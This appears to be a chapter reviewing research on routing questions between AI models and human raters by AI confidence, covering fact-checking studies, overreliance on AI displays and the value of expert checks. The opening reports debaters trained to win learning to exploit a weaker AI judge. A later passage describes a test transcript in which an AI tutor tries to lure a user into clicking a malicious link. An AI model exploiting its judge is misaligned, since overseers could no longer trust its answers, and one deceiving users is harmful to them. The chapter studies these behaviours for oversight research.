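Training debaters to win over a judge can also teach them the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and others that trained debaters with a weaker AI model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. If debaters found similar tricks that worked on people, a human judge would become less doubtful as the errors grew, and only someone with an answer key would notice.

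## Experiments in which confidence decides who answers

In the experiments described so far, people had to decide how much weight to give an uncertainty signal. *Confidence-based routing* replaces that decision with a fixed rule, which keeps the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is high and passes the question to a person when it is low. The person doesn't have to interpret a confidence score such as "62%", or even see it.

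### Setting the threshold

A developer can set up such a rule in four steps:

1. Run the AI on questions with known answers and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Have people answer the same questions, to learn how accurate they are where the AI is unsure.
3. Choose the threshold that gives the most right answers when the AI handles everything above it and people handle the rest.
4. Apply that threshold to new questions.

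Only the first three steps need ground truth, so someone with an answer key can set a threshold for many people without one, as long as the new questions resemble those in the key.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows how well a model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The model made 89 errors on 1,218 test prompts, an error rate of 7.3%. The 80% of answers it was most confident in contained only 25 of those errors, an error rate of 2.6%, and the other 243 answers contained 64. But the model was still right on about 74% of those 243, so whoever took them over would have to be right more often than that to reduce errors. In the study, a stronger AI model took them over, not a person.

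A high confidence threshold is not a safeguard unless someone has checked it against known answers. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model labelling texts gave 78% of items on an empathy task a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38.3% of those labels were right. Checking against a small answer key still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the model's accuracy. If 95 of 100 answers above the threshold are right, the true rate could be from about 89% to 98%.

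### Fact-checking with a search engine

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had rated every sentence, and their majority verdict was the ground truth.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. They used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of outputs that agreed with it as its confidence, so the model never had to state how sure it was.

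The human raters were 475 online workers not selected for fact-checking skill. They could search the web, and each sentence got 5.5 usable ratings on average. The table compares the AI, the raters' majority vote, and a rule that passed a sentence to the raters if the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The last column follows from the other two.

| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | 280 at or below 62% | Other 1,638 |
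|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
| People | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| Routing rule | 89.3% | 71.3% | about 92% |

People got about 30 more of the 280 doubtful sentences right than the AI did. Those extra right answers equal 1.6% of all the sentences and account for the whole gain. The override condition holds here because people beat the AI on the sentences they received, although they were worse overall. If the raters had chosen answers by coin flip, the same rule would have lost about 29 right answers and lowered accuracy to 86.2%.

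Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they scored it, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so that advantage didn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. A bigger limitation is that the AI made about 125 of its roughly 236 errors with confidence above 62%, so no person saw them.

### What to show the person who gets the doubtful cases

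The AI had already researched the 280 sentences, and its work might help the raters even though its verdicts were worse than theirs. The researchers compared ten conditions at the same time, with about 72 different people in each. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group read two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts.

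The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Evidence was the only help that raised accuracy significantly. It helped where the AI was right and did no harm where the AI was wrong. The fuller display helped more where the AI was right, but it also led people to accept the AI's mistakes, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Opposing arguments had no significant effect in either direction. Their display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and raters may have ignored them.

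One likely reason for the difference is that raters had to draw their own conclusion from the quotations, whereas a verdict gave them one. Another possible reason is that the quotations, which a program had checked word for word, could be accurate even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Showing the AI's confidence did not protect people from its errors. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict with a percentage did significantly worse than unaided raters, whether or not they also saw its reasoning. The percentage may not have caused this, because people who saw the reasoning and verdict without it overrelied at least as much. But it should have been a strong warning, since it was never above 62% on these 280 sentences and the instructions explained that it could be read as the chance that the AI was right.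 Showing people the percentage did not raise accuracy, although a rule that acted on it did.

In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

### The effect of practice

The researchers then collected more ratings with the evidence display to take majority votes. On the 280 sentences, individual ratings were 75.1% accurate and majority votes 84.5%. Routing with these votes raised accuracy on the full set from 89.3% to 91.3%.

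Some of those two points probably came from practice, because the new round was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. The ten-way comparison is a fairer test of the evidence display because all its groups worked at the same time. In that comparison, evidence raised individual accuracy by six points, or about 17 of the 280 sentences, which equals about 0.9 points on the full set.

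A later round supports this reading. Unaided raters, now more experienced, got 74.1% of the doubtful sentences right, almost as many as the earlier raters with evidence. Routing to them gave 90.3% accuracy overall, and adding evidence raised this only to 90.5%, so the display now had almost no benefit. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still beat the AI alone in every version.

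A display that helps beginners may hold the same people back a few months later, so a developer would have to keep measuring people's performance as well as the AI's.

### A wider range of questions

Xu and colleagues tested whether routing also works outside fact-checking. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, long stories, reasoning puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They dropped one source from the routing tests because the AI, GPT-5-mini, already got 98.3% of that source's questions right.

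The model answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers averaged the confidence of the runs that gave the most common answer. They used 40% of the questions to calibrate this average and choose thresholds, then tested the rules on the other 952, which avoids the problem with Jain's threshold. The 420 participants were online fact-checkers who could use the web and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on those tools.

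On the test questions, people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9%, and the best routing rules 69.3%. The gain over the AI alone was about four questions, far too few to rule out chance. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The two accuracy figures imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28% of questions, roughly three times as many. A rule therefore has to be very selective about replacing the AI's answer with a person's, and the rules Xu and colleagues tested kept the AI's answer on 93–99% of questions.

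Three of the four extra right answers came from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions whose answers people can look up, and the fourth came from GPQA.

The researchers also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least sure. One, described in the section on sandwiching, was to show people the AI's two most likely answers. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly on questions where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. The accuracy of majority votes rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

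The other kind of help applied routing within a question. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those on which it was at least 80% confident, and left the rest to a person. It then combined the answers. This raised majority accuracy on FACTS Search from 45% to 55%, but lowered overall accuracy from 35.2% to 29.5%. It failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model split the task into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, and none of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

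### Whether people beat the AI where it is unsure

Sending questions to people can help only if they answer those questions more accurately than the AI does. The next table compares their accuracy in both studies, using the majority votes of people working without AI help. The rows for Xu and colleagues cover the 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident.

| Doubtful questions | Number | AI | People |
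|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, all sources | 122 | 37.7% | 35.2% |
| – FACTS Search | 20 | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| – GPQA Diamond | 12 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| – Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| – Long stories | 16 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| – Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0% | 0% |
| – Deception transcripts | 17 | 82.4% | 52.9% |

The fact-checkers clearly passed the test. Xu's participants narrowly failed it overall, though they did better than the AI on FACTS Search. The numbers for single sources are tiny, and the GPQA result is especially doubtful because the right answer was always listed first, though the researchers think the order probably made little difference.

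The most likely explanation for the contrast is that Jain's raters could partly verify the answers. Someone who doesn't know whether a sentence about algae and fertiliser is true can still easily look it up, so these raters were more like the parent with the package leaflet than like non-experts in the strict sense. Xu's participants could search too, but searching is little help to someone who can't follow an organic chemistry question. The studies also used different AI models and confidence measures, which may explain part of the contrast.

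Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which used 3,957 items from eight sources. Many of the items asked people to judge an AI's behaviour. The 416 raters were nearly as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (62.5% compared with 65.3%). They were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of items, so there was more to gain from combining their answers than in Xu's study. Yet across 260 combinations of source, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, even the routing rule that did best in hindsight averaged 0.3 points below whichever was more accurate, the AI or the people.

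FACTS Search was again an exception. Routing questions between people and Sonnet raised accuracy from 81.2% to as much as 86.2%. When the AI was Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 89.2% on the same questions, the best rule added only 0.4 points. Even on questions that people can look up, they have fewer errors to correct when the AI is more accurate.

Low confidence was also a poor guide to whether people or the model would do better. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which at most three of Sonnet's five sampled answers agreed. On cultural knowledge questions, people alone were right 33 times and Sonnet alone 17 times, but on reasoning puzzles, people alone were right 11 times and Sonnet alone 17 times.

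AI help made people less useful as a check here too. When raters saw three candidate answers in random order, with no confidence shown, their majority vote was right on 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. The researchers can't show that they assigned people to these groups at random, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction matches the overreliance in Jain's experiment.

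### Sending the doubtful questions to experts

If laypeople can't beat the AI on the questions it is unsure about, the same rule can be used to send those questions to someone who can. If an expert were right on 95% of Jain's 280 doubtful sentences, overall accuracy would rise from 87.7% to 92.7%, compared with 89.3% when laypeople handled them. Having the expert check all 1,918 sentences would raise accuracy to 95%, but would take almost seven times as many consultations.

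The gain per question also determines how much a check is worth. On doubtful sentences, the lay majority vote is right 10.8 percentage points more often than the AI, so if an error costs $100, the vote saves an average of $10.80 per sentence. The expert saves $34.50. If checking a sentence costs $10, the net saving is $0.80 with the lay vote and $24.50 with the expert.

Questions on which the AI has low confidence may be hard for experts too. If experts were no more accurate on Jain's doubtful sentences than the specialists in *DeepFact* were on their claims (60.8%), they would add almost nothing to the AI's 60.5%. On harder material, experts have a lower AI accuracy to beat. GPT-5-mini got four of the 12 doubtful GPQA questions right, and experts at their usual 65% accuracy would get about eight. Xu and colleagues did not test experts, but they expect that results could be very different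 with them, particularly on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

Experts can correct only the errors that are sent to them. In Jain's study, 125 wrong answers had confidence above the threshold and were never sent, so even a perfect expert would have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. The problem was worse on Xu's deception transcripts, where none of the 39 confidence measures the researchers tried separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. A threshold on such a measure picks questions almost at random, so it offers no advantage over a random audit.

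Shi and colleagues found the same weakness in a task where the AI had to judge whether an instruction to a household robot was safe to carry out. In 39 cases, people correctly judged an instruction unsafe but Sonnet answered all five times that it was safe, and the routing rule kept the AI's verdict. They also tried choosing who answers by topic instead of confidence, using written rules based on where people had done better in Xu's study. Those rules averaged about one point below the AI alone, so people's strengths on one set of questions did not carry over to the next.
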